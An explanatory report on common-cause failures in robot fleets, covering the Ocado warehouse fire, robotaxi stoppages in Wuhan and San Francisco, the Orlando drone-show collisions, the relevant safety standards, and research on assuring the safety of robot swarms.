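Ocado, a British online grocer, packs its robots and goods more tightly than Amazon does. Ti Insight describes Ocado's storage as a cube-shaped stack with robots driving over the top. The robots run on a grid of rails and lift crates out of the stack below. Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, had more than 1,000 robots, according to TheBigRedGuide.

Ocado's Erith warehouse caught fire on 16 July 2021. Retail Systems' *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision* quotes Ocado as saying the fire "appeared" to have started when three robots collided. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported later that month that the London Fire Brigade considered the cause unclear. Ocado's account is plausible, but no official finding appears to have confirmed it.

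It is also unclear why the robots would have collided. A collision-free plan works only if every robot is in its planned position. If a wheel slips and a robot stops halfway into the next cell, the scheduler may send another robot into that cell. On a crowded grid, a third robot can then hit the wreck before the scheduler responds. A crash can start a fire by damaging a battery or a cable.

The stack makes such a fire hard to put out. Burning material can fall between the crates, and the narrow gaps can draw hot air upwards like a chimney. Sprinkler water lands on the top crates and may not reach the flames below, and firefighters can't get to the middle because there are no aisles. The fire brigade called the Erith fire "very deep-seated", according to The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*. The sprinklers came on, and about 800 workers left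 the building without anyone being hurt. About 100 firefighters fought the fire, which was under control at 2.17 on Saturday morning.

ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire* reports that the fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid. But the whole warehouse stopped, which at its full capacity of 150,000 orders a week meant losing over 21,000 orders a day. Robots can't work around firefighters, one bent rail could cause another collision, and smoke and water can spoil food far from the flames. A fire would also close a conventional warehouse, but its wide aisles would slow the flames and give firefighters a way in.

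CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that Ocado lost its entire Andover warehouse in 2019 after an electrical fault.

Ocado expected Erith to be running again within days. There seems to be no detailed public account of what it changed on the robots or the grid, so outsiders can't judge whether a similar collision would still start a fire. Possible measures include heat sensors inside the stack, batteries that survive a crash, and fire breaks that divide the stack into blocks. Fire breaks take up storage space, which the dense design is meant to save. A dead zone could keep other robots from driving into the wreck, but it wouldn't stop the fire from spreading underneath.

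### What the standards require

The main international standard for mobile warehouse robots is ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023). It covers driverless trucks, including what manufacturers call autonomous mobile robots. It sets requirements for brakes, speed control, stability, battery charging, emergency stops and restarting after a stop. The truck must also have a way to detect people in its path. This can be a bumper that stops the truck on contact, or a "virtual bumper", a sensor that makes it stop, slow down or change course before contact.

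The standard also distinguishes a confined zone, an enclosed space meant to keep everyone out, from a restricted zone, which keeps out only unauthorised people. A robot floor that trained workers enter in vests better fits the definition of a restricted zone. For places open to the public, the standard refers readers to ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

ISO 3691-4 excludes trucks guided solely by mechanical means such as rails. The exclusion probably covers robots like Ocado's, which run on rails, although software decides where they turn. More general rules still apply to them. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) points out that companies should take type-A and type-B standards into account in any workplace.

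The American R15.08 standards divide responsibility among three parties. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, Part 1 is for the manufacturer, Part 2 for the integrator, who installs the robots at a site, and Part 3 for the company that uses them. Part 2 requires the integrator to assess the risks of the whole installation, reduce them to an acceptable level and tell the user which ones remain, according to The Robot Report. Part 3, which A3 (2026) published in April, covers changes after installation to the robots' surroundings and how they are used. A new version of the scheduler would be an obvious reason to repeat the risk assessment.

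Both standards cover the scheduler to some extent. ISO 3691-4 counts traffic control as part of a "driverless truck system", but none of its main requirement headings covers it. In April, ISO (2026) registered a draft revision whose scope still allows the control system to be separate from the truck. R15.08-2 is more explicit about groups, since it covers fleets that operate as one system. An integrator who follows it should consider what happens if the scheduler sends a robot towards a worker.

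The scheduler, like a learned policy, has to be as reliable as a safety function only if the robots do not have reliable scanners and brakes of their own.

Neither standard is designed to limit how fast people work at the stations. A worker who reaches into a shelf 3,000 times a shift may never enter a robot's path, although a risk assessment could still include the repetitive work, which ISO 12100 lists as an ergonomic hazard. A limit like the one from *Project Elderwand* would be technically easy to add because the scheduler already decides when the next pod arrives.

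## Robot fleets that stop or go wrong together

The fire at Ocado's site in Erith may have started with three robots, but it stopped a fleet of more than 1,000. The robots in a fleet share a service, map, scheduler or software version, and a fault in the shared part can stop them all even without a fire or collision. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables or misdirects many machines at once. On public roads, such a failure also affects drivers, ambulance crews and firefighters who never chose to use the robots.

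### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, the internet company Baidu's driverless taxi service, stopped in traffic in the central Chinese city of Wuhan. The first cars stopped at 20:57, according to a police notice in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video cited by The Standard that the outage affected at least 100 cars. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000, so roughly a tenth of it may have stopped.

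An article on the Chinese news site iFeng (July 2026) reports that the robotaxis stopped on the second and third ring roads and other main roads. Some stood in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) points out that robotaxis should generally pull over to a safe place when something goes wrong, but these cars stopped where they were.

The doors opened, but getting out wasn't always safe. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times) describes a passenger whose screen showed that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and got out alone. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring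 Road. He stayed inside because of the traffic, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

Other passengers reported that the SOS button didn't work. One called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to iFeng (August 2026). Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car and had helped everyone out by the early hours of 1 April. They also towed the cars away.

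The police said nobody was injured, but Futurism, citing WIRED, reports at least three collisions. In one, a driver hit a stopped robotaxi after the car in front of him suddenly changed lanes to avoid it. In another, a van ran into the back of a robotaxi and badly damaged it, though a witness quoted in Slashdot's *Robotaxi Outage In China Leaves Passengers Stranded On Highways* thought the two people standing beside it looked unharmed. These reports don't contradict the police account, but the police issued their statement around midnight, so it can't include injuries noticed the next day, such as a neck injury.

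The cause is unconfirmed. The police gave only a preliminary finding of a "system malfunction", and an automated message in Lu's car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars were more likely to have lost contact with Baidu's central system than to have had a driving software failure. iFeng's July article states as fact that the cars lost their cloud connection but names no official source. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings. By September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily (2026).

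A lost connection is plausible. Lu said his car left the main carriageway once the SOS service responded, which suggests its motors and steering still worked.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. The Chinese government then stopped issuing new permits for highly automated cars nationwide and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Companies couldn't enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities (Fortune, 2026). China was allowing robotaxis again by 23 July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

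In early August, passengers could again book Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, though some people in one district waited a long time without getting a car. According to FintecDaily, the service updated its risk notice on 18 August, and the notice lists network failures and lost communication among the known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. It does not cover the drivers behind the robotaxi, who have not accepted those risks.

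### One stopped car or a thousand

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis around the clock, and each one is stopped by a fault for one hour in every 1,000. If the cars fail independently, the average number stopped at any time is

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

Sometimes it is two or three, but ten or more cars would stand still together for only about one hour in a thousand years.

Now suppose the cars themselves never fail, but all of them depend on one cloud service that fails for one hour in every 1,000. All 1,000 cars then stop at the same time, for a total of almost nine hours a year, and run normally otherwise. The average number of stopped cars is still one, so the two fleets would seem equally reliable to anyone who compared only the averages.

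In most real fleets, cars sometimes stop one at a time and sometimes all together. Reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the "beta factor". If the shared service accounts for 5 per cent of the downtime, the average number of stopped cars is still one, but the whole fleet stands still for about 26 minutes a year. Those 26 minutes matter most to the emergency services, because the company's staff can deal with cars that stop one at a time.

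A recovery crew might need half an hour to reach a stopped car, help the passengers out and tow it away. If the cars fail independently and each failure lasts an hour, about one car stops every hour, and one crew is idle half the time. If 100 cars stop at once, ten crews need five hours, even if the traffic jam doesn't delay them. The passengers also all call customer service at once, and those who can't get through call the police. This overload probably explains much of what passengers experienced in Wuhan, whatever caused the outage.

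### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, then began stopping at junctions and in traffic lanes. Unlike in Wuhan, there is a fairly detailed account of the cause.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe. The assistant gives advice and doesn't take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). During the power cut, so many cars asked for confirmation that a queue built up, and some of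 them waited at the junctions.

Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a city hearing in March 2026. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages as cars. Waymo said at the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

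Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 assistants serve San Francisco and each request takes a minute, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, 800 cars might send five requests a minute. During the power cut, suppose each moving car reaches a dark junction every four minutes and asks for help at one in five of them, or once every 20 minutes. The fleet would then send 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer.

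The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that new requests fall to the rate the assistants can handle. That happens when 400 cars are moving and 400 are waiting, and each request then takes about 20 minutes to get through. Assistants could roughly keep up if there were twice as many of them or if cars asked for help half as often. The real queue could get worse because waiting cars block others, which this calculation leaves out. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistants treat each car separately.

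City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA lists at least three cars, which delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A 40-minute delay can kill a patient, so the number of cars is a poor measure of the danger.

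Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, though the software contributed by having all the cars request confirmation at the same time.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also says it has trained its hotline staff better and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. But at the hearing it declined to reveal the ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would have more capacity. Without that information, outsiders can't work out whether the queue would be shorter next time.

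### When stopping isn't safe

Stopping is usually a reasonable response for a single car that can't continue safely. It removes the car's kinetic energy, which is about 190,000 joules for a two-tonne car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. A stopped car also stays upright without power, unlike a humanoid. On a quiet street, a driver approaching at 30 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop within about 18 metres of seeing it.

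On a ring road where traffic moves at 80 kilometres per hour, the same driver needs about 69 metres to stop. If the car in front swerves and reveals a stopped robotaxi 40 metres ahead, the driver covers 33 metres before braking and hits the robotaxi at about 72 kilometres per hour. The driver in Wuhan who described a similar collision may have been travelling more slowly, but faced the same danger.

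Stopping in a traffic lane may be the best choice for one car whose steering or sensors have failed, because police can close the lane and have the car towed. If 100 cars stop together, the police can't protect them all, and tow crews have to get through the resulting traffic jam. Whether it is safe for a robotaxi to stop therefore depends on how many others are stopping at the same time, and a car can't get this information if it has lost its connection.

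### The same mistake in hundreds of drones

A fleet can also go wrong while it keeps moving. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements put on a light show with 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some collided, and a drone hit a child in the face and chest. DroneDJ's *Misaligned drones, tech failures* (2025) reports that the boy was seven and needed open-heart surgery.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how a drone show failed. A few drones wouldn't accept their launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show. Afterwards, all but two drones showed green, and the crew removed those two. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, and the position of the show was rotated by 7 degrees. The drones didn't rise in even layers at take-off. They collided as they moved to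 their first formation, and many fell.

Rotating the show by 7 degrees moves a drone that is 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. If all the drones rotate together, the distances between them don't change, so the missing flight paths are a more likely cause of the collisions. The rotation also brought the virtual fence, meant to keep the drones in their area, too close to the audience. The crew had set this fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which further reduced the safety area between the drones and the audience.

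Checking each robot separately can miss a common-cause failure, as the green lights show. A drone can have a charged battery, working motors and a good connection but still lack the right flight path. Someone also needed to compare the data on the drones with the show plan. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, but the sequence of events makes a shared setup error much more plausible than hundreds of separate faults.

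After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he judged that pausing and recovering them would be more dangerous. His reasoning is plausible, since stopping hundreds of drones mid-formation could cause new collisions. The drones still flying landed without further trouble. Sky Elements later proposed more preparation time, extra training, and a check by the chief pilot or a second in command before each show. The check is probably the most useful, as long as that person looks at the data on the drones and doesn't just ask whether the crew has sent it.

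### Keeping a fault from reaching the whole fleet

A robotaxi needs a **local fallback**, a way to reach a safe place without help from the cloud or a remote assistant. If it loses its connection on a ring road but its sensors, steering and brakes still work, it could take the next exit and park. If the exit is too far away, it could use an emergency lane. It should stop in a traffic lane only if it can't safely do either. The car has to carry the maps and software it needs for this. An operator can test the fallback cheaply by cutting the connection to one car on a closed track.

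Letting a disconnected car finish its trip is risky because nobody could help it at a confusing roadworks site, and a passenger who felt ill might be unable to reach anyone. Driving a short distance to a parking place is a sensible compromise. The fallback also has to work for many cars at once, since 100 cars heading for the same exit could block it. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

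In San Francisco, a fallback would have needed a time limit. A car that had waited a minute for confirmation could have crossed when the junction was clear, or turned off the road and parked. Waymo added the confirmation checks out of caution, so removing too many could cause collisions instead of traffic jams.

A local fallback doesn't help if a bad software update breaks the fallback too. Operators can limit this risk with **staged updates**, which go to a few cars first. For example, a new version might have a fault that stops a car about once in 500 hours of driving. If ten cars run it for 24 hours, they drive 240 hours in total, and the chance that the fault appears is about 38 per cent. If 100 cars then run it for another day, the chance rises to over 99 per cent. The operator can withdraw the update after a handful of stoppages, whereas about two cars would stop every hour if all 1,000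 received it at once.

Staged updates protect much less against faults that need a rare trigger. A version that works well for a month may still fail in the next power cut, when every car meets the same conditions. Staged updates also don't protect against the failure of a service that all versions use. The drone crew could have used the same idea by launching a few drones first, but this would have revealed the error only if those drones visibly left their planned paths.

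An operator can also divide the fleet into **separate failure domains**, groups that don't share the parts most likely to fail. Each group might have its own servers and network connection. The table assumes that each group's service is down for one hour in 1,000, independently of the others, and that ten crews clear the cars, at half an hour per car.

| Number of groups | Cars in each group | Hours a year with at least one group stopped | Time to clear one group |
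|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 50 hours |
| 10 | 100 | 87 | 5 hours |
| 50 | 20 | 427 | 1 hour |

Every row has an average of one stopped car. Dividing the fleet makes outages more frequent but smaller, which is worthwhile if crews can handle the smaller ones. With ten groups, two or more would be down together for about 23 minutes a year.

This calculation is optimistic because groups often share something that nobody has noticed. Ten sets of servers are of little use if they all depend on the same mobile network, or if one engineer can send a wrong map to every group. Ten groups may also be too few. If about 100 of 1,000 cars in Wuhan stopped, the outage was about the size of one failed group, and passengers still waited up to two hours.

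A regulator could therefore **limit each operator's fleet size** according to how many stopped cars it can recover. If a city wanted every stopped car off the road within an hour, the ten crews in the example could handle 20. A limit of 20 cars per failure domain would allow a larger fleet than a limit of 20 in total, but the operator would have to prove that its domains are separate. A limit on the whole fleet is cruder but harder to get wrong, though it still wouldn't cover the failure of a mobile network that several operators share.

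Strict limits on fleet size could cause more injuries than they prevent if robotaxis are safer than human drivers on ordinary days. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. This is the company's own claim, and it is an average that doesn't describe what happens when many cars fail together. Requiring a local fallback and enough recovery staff before fleets grow seems better than keeping them small permanently.

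Cities may have little power to require any of this. A San Francisco supervisor complained at the hearing that the city can't regulate Waymo because California does. He also said that a city employee spent roughly 50 minutes on hold, compared with the 30 seconds the law requires.

### China's standard for automated driving

China approved a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to a ministry announcement in Inner Mongolia News (2026). It covers passenger and goods vehicles at two levels of automation. At level 3, the vehicle drives itself under certain conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, the vehicle does all the driving within a set area. The standard doesn't apply to automated parking.

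The standard requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. It also sets requirements for when and how a car carries out its "minimum-risk strategy", the response meant to bring it to a safe state. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety management and the product's safety file, and an independent laboratory then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road.

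The rule most relevant to Wuhan concerns lost communication. iFeng's July article describes the version in the draft completed on 16 June. Under that draft, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the system must use its onboard equipment to carry out a reasonable control strategy and may not leave the problem to a remote assistant. TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance, but doesn't say whether the wording of this rule changed.

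If the rule survived, it requires a local fallback, though much depends on what counts as "reasonable". A manufacturer might argue that stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is reasonable, and it can be for one car on a slow street. Tests should therefore include a lost connection on an elevated road, where the car would have to find somewhere better to stop.

The comparison with a human driver is less useful for fleets, because one fault doesn't normally make 100 human drivers stop in the fast lane within the same hour. A car could match a good driver on every test and still belong to a fleet that can block a city. The ministry's summary includes no limit on how many cars may depend on one service.

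Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* notes that the new standard replaces a recommended one from 2024, and that a Baidu company was among its drafters. Manufacturers normally help write technical standards, but Baidu's role makes the missing findings from Wuhan more of a problem, because Baidu presumably knows what happened to its cars while other manufacturers and the public don't.

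### The FAA's conditions for drone groups

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, known as Part 107, normally allow one person to fly only one drone at a time. A company that wants one pilot to fly hundreds needs a waiver. The FAA grants a waiver only if it finds that the company can operate safely under the waiver's terms, and it can add conditions specific to the operation. This lets the agency assess the whole group of drones, which testing a single drone wouldn't allow.

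Sky Elements had a waiver for the Orlando show. The FAA suspended it after the accident, according to DroneDJ, and the FAA also lists the suspension of a remote pilot's licence for several safety violations at the show. A waiver can require good procedures, but the FAA grants it before the crew sets up on the day. In Orlando, the crew restarted the fleet minutes before take-off, so the flight paths needed a last check after the restart.

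## Swarms without a central controller

In a robot swarm, each robot reacts to whatever is nearby and exchanges messages with its neighbours. Because the swarm has no central controller, it can't be halted by the failure of a shared service, which may be what halted the robotaxis in Wuhan. But nobody programs the group's overall behaviour, so engineers have to find out whether it is safe.

Researchers at the University of Bristol have studied this problem with a swarm for a public cloakroom, in which small robots store and return guests' jackets. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a service for events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

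### How simple rules produce group behaviour

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of this job with robots 25 centimetres wide. The jackets sit on carriers, which are platforms that a robot can drive under and lift. Each robot follows roughly these rules:

- Drive around at random until the cameras detect a carrier.
- Drive under the carrier and lift it.
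- Drive around at random with the carrier as far as the deposit area, put it down and start again.
- Turn away from walls and other robots.

None of these rules assigns a carrier to a particular robot or plans a route. The carriers still end up along one wall because the robots put them down there.

The same rules can also cause a jam. Suppose three robots meet in a corner. The first turns away from the second and faces the third, then turns again and faces the wall. The others do the same, and all three spend a minute dodging one another. If the corner has a fire exit, they block it, even though none of them is faulty and no rule covers the exit.

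The row of carriers and the jam are emergent behaviour, unlike the shapes in a drone light show, where each drone follows a flight path that somebody planned. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also does not count group patterns that a central controller prescribes as emergent.

### Why testing one robot is not enough

A robot tested alone has only walls to avoid, so the test can't reveal jams between robots. The number of possible encounters also grows faster than the number of robots. *N* robots form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 robots form 45 pairs and 100 robots form 4,950.

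The number of joint states grows even faster. Each robot in the cloakroom study has six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and a separate avoidance state for each of these. Two robots can be in 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of states, and ten robots in about 60 million. For 100 robots, the number of combinations has 78 digits, even without counting positions, speeds and battery levels.

Engineers don't have to test every combination. Robots with short-range sensors and radio react only to their neighbours, and Winfield and Nembrini (2005) point out in *Safety in Numbers* that only so many neighbours fit around a robot, whether the swarm has 100 members or 10,000. With six neighbours each, 100 robots form only 300 neighbouring pairs at any one time. If the robots are identical, an engineer can also count how many are in each state without tracking which ones, which reduces the 60 million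 combinations for ten robots to 3,003. However, the count leaves out where the robots are. Four robots avoiding obstacles are harmless if they are spread around the room but harmful if they are all at the exit.

### Do numbers bring safety?

Researchers often describe swarms as robust. Winfield and Nembrini list several possible reasons: a swarm has no shared component whose failure stops every robot, each robot is simple and so less likely to break, and the other robots can carry on when one breaks. Probability theory supports the last reason if robustness means getting the job done.

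If each of *N* robots works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least *k* of them work is

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−*i*</sup>, added up for every *i* from *k* to *N*

C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots out of *N*. Suppose a cloakroom has ten robots, each works on a given evening with probability 0.9, and five are enough to serve the guests. *P* is then 0.99985, so the service breaks down on about one evening in 6,800. But the probability that at least one robot is faulty is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.65.

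| Robots | Probability that at least five work | Probability that at least one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.99985 | 0.65 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.88 |
| 100 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The middle column matters most if a faulty robot just stands idle. If a single faulty robot can hurt someone, the last column matters more, and its figures get worse with every robot the operator adds. Most faults are harmless. If one in a hundred makes a robot dangerous, the probability that a group contains a dangerous robot is about 1 per cent with ten robots and 10 per cent with 100.

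The formula also leaves out common-cause failures, which can happen even without a central service because identical robots have the same design errors. Winfield and Nembrini's study covers only random faults, and they treat design errors as a separate, harder problem.

### A broken robot that holds back the rest

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the claim that swarms are robust on ten e-pucks, small laboratory robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Two rules kept the group together. Each robot turned away from anything too close, and after 2.5 seconds without having to do so, it turned towards the centre of the robots around it, which it detected by their flashing infrared lights.

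A third rule made the group move. A robot lit by the beacon kept slightly more distance from its neighbours than one in the shade. Since the robots at the front were the ones in the light, the group drifted towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. A single robot couldn't have found the way, because its sensor detected only whether the beacon was shining on it, not the direction of the light. The movement emerged only in groups of at least five robots.

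Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish three faults. A robot that fails completely becomes an obstacle, and the others drive round it. A robot whose infrared sensors fail may wander off. A robot whose motors fail stands still, but its lights keep flashing, so the others still count it as a member of the group and keep turning back towards it. It holds the swarm like an anchor until the pull of the beacon is strong enough to break the others free. They measured how long this took, with ten trials for each case:

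| Fault | Average time to leave the broken robots behind |
|---|---|
| No delay from a fault (for comparison) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot's motors fail | 879 seconds |
| Two robots' motors fail | 1,279 seconds |

A robot that had failed completely therefore delayed the swarm by about one minute, and a robot that had lost only its motors delayed it by about nine minutes. The times varied a lot between trials, but the difference is too large to dismiss. With two failed motors, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten trials, and up to three working robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

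Adding robots makes this worse. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has farther to go before its last member is clear of the broken robot. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, speed falls with the square root of *N* and the swarm's diameter grows with the square root of *N*, so the escape time grows in proportion to *N*, at about 88 seconds per robot. More robots also break down during that longer time. The model assumes that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, and that the swarm can cope as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed. Putting these values into the formula for *k* out of *N* gives:

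| Robots | Escape time | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can cope with | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 26 | 10 | almost 0 |

Forty robots is not a general limit for swarms. In the model, every failure is a motor failure, and Bjerknes and Winfield concede that the limit of one tenth comes from tests with only ten robots. Robots that lasted ten times as long would also allow a swarm roughly ten times as large. Still, the model shows that adding robots does not always make a swarm more reliable.

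Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, also concludes that adding robots can't solve the problems that partly failed robots cause, and that a swarm has to deal with them actively. Winfield (2015), in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, suggests that large swarms need something like an immune system. A newer idea is to act before a robot fails. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues that many faults develop gradually, so a robot can go for repair while it still works. This did at least as well as reacting to failures in almost all the cases tested.

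A simpler remedy might have been to have each e-puck switch off its lights if it detected that its wheels weren't turning. The other robots would then have treated it as an obstacle, which might have cut the delay from nine minutes to about one.

### Faults that matter to people

A fault that is harmless to the swarm may still be dangerous to a person. Winfield and Nembrini assessed six possible faults in a related swarm that used radio to stay together. They rated motor failure as potentially serious because a robot that cannot move holds the group in place. They rated a failed radio as minor because the others carry on without the lost robot. They also rated failed obstacle sensors as minor because the other robots avoid the faulty one, but they added that collisions might be a problem in some circumstances.

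In a public cloakroom, Winfield and Nembrini's ranking of failures by seriousness is almost reversed. A robot with failed motors stands still, and guests can usually walk round it. One with failed obstacle sensors can drive into somebody's ankles, and one that has lost contact may wander to the top of a staircase. Winfield and Nembrini were asking whether a swarm could finish a task such as surrounding an oil spill, and their ratings are reasonable for that purpose. An engineer who wants to protect guests has to repeat the analysis and rate each failure by the injuries it could cause.

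### The AERoS process

AERoS, short for Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms, is a six-stage process for gathering evidence that a swarm is safe. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from guidance on machine learning and use the cloakroom to explain it. At every stage, the developers also write down why their evidence supports the claim that the swarm is safe, and these arguments together form the safety case.

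In the first step, **scoping**, the developers describe the cloakroom, the robots' sensors and radios, and what the group is supposed to achieve. They also list hazards for the group as a whole, such as robots blocking an important path.

In the **safety requirements** stage, they turn the hazards into limits that someone can check. The proposed examples include:

| Subject | Example of a requirement |
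|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 m/s | Fewer than one a day without faults, fewer than two with faults |
| Weight | Robot under 3 kg, load under 2 kg |
| Speed near guests | Under 0.25 m/s within 3 metres |
| Speed near trained staff | Under 0.5 m/s within 2 metres |
| Encounters | The whole swarm comes within 2 metres of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds |
| Standing still | Fewer than 10 per cent of robots stationary outside the delivery site |
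| Supervision | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots |
| Surroundings | Only places where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are |

A fully loaded robot moving at 0.25 metres per second has less than 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, so a single collision would hardly hurt, though a guest could trip over the robot. A group is more dangerous, because several robots in front of an exit could delay a crowd trying to leave.

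Some of the limits look hard to meet. If every handover of a jacket counts as an encounter, serving 50 guests would take over an hour and a half, and serving 10,000 would take almost 13 days. The location devices are also a weak point, since guests may well leave them in the jackets they hand in. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked all but the one about location devices in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square, but the numbers are still best read as illustrations.

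**Data management** covers what the developers will test and measure. For example, simulations must include slopes of up to 20 degrees and robots whose communications have failed completely. They must also cover each kind of fault fairly. A box counts as delivered only if all four of its feet are in the delivery zone. Robots may use only information they could really have, such as messages from robots within 5 metres.

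The developers then **model the emergent behaviour**, which means finding rules for the single robot that produce the desired result in the group. They can write the rules by hand, copy them from nature or let software evolve them. If the swarm has too many hard collisions in tests, they might lower the robots' top speed or add a camera, then test again.

**Verification** checks the finished rules against each safety requirement, using whichever method suits that requirement. A faulty wheel is difficult to describe mathematically, so it would be tested in simulation or on real robots. A mathematical model is better for calculating how long robots are likely to stand still.

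In the last stage, **deployment**, the developers put the rules on real robots, record where behaviour is likely to differ from the tests, and try out the swarm in a controlled storage area where it can't obstruct the emergency services. They must be able to shut down the whole swarm.

AERoS is useful because it requires developers to set limits for the group before they design the robot. But its 2023 description didn't include a complete worked example. AERoS also doesn't cover robots that learn, so developers who gave the cloakroom robots a learned policy would have to assure that policy separately.

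### What the cloakroom tests found

The 2024 study checked two of the requirements in a room 3.7 metres square, with five robots and three carriers. No robot was supposed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one could be in an amber zone around it. The study also kept the requirement that fewer than 10 per cent of robots be stationary, which with five robots means none.

Abeywickrama and colleagues ran a simple simulation 1,000 times, a detailed physics simulation 10 times and real robots 5 times, with each run lasting 200 seconds. They also used the simulation data to build mathematical models for a model checker, a program that checks every possible path through a model and gives an example if any path breaks a rule. In the model based on the simple simulation, the first such path reached the red zone at the eleventh time step, about 11 seconds in.

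All the methods found that the robots broke the fire exit rule, but they disagreed about how much. In the model based on the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 time steps. The other two tests gave these averages per run:

| | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
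| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The real robots crowded into the amber zone for four times as long as the detailed simulation predicted. Part of the difference may be chance, because the robots move at random and there were only five runs. The tracking cameras also lost sight of robots at times, once for almost 23 seconds. Even so, a developer who had relied on the simulation could have badly underestimated the crowding near the exit.

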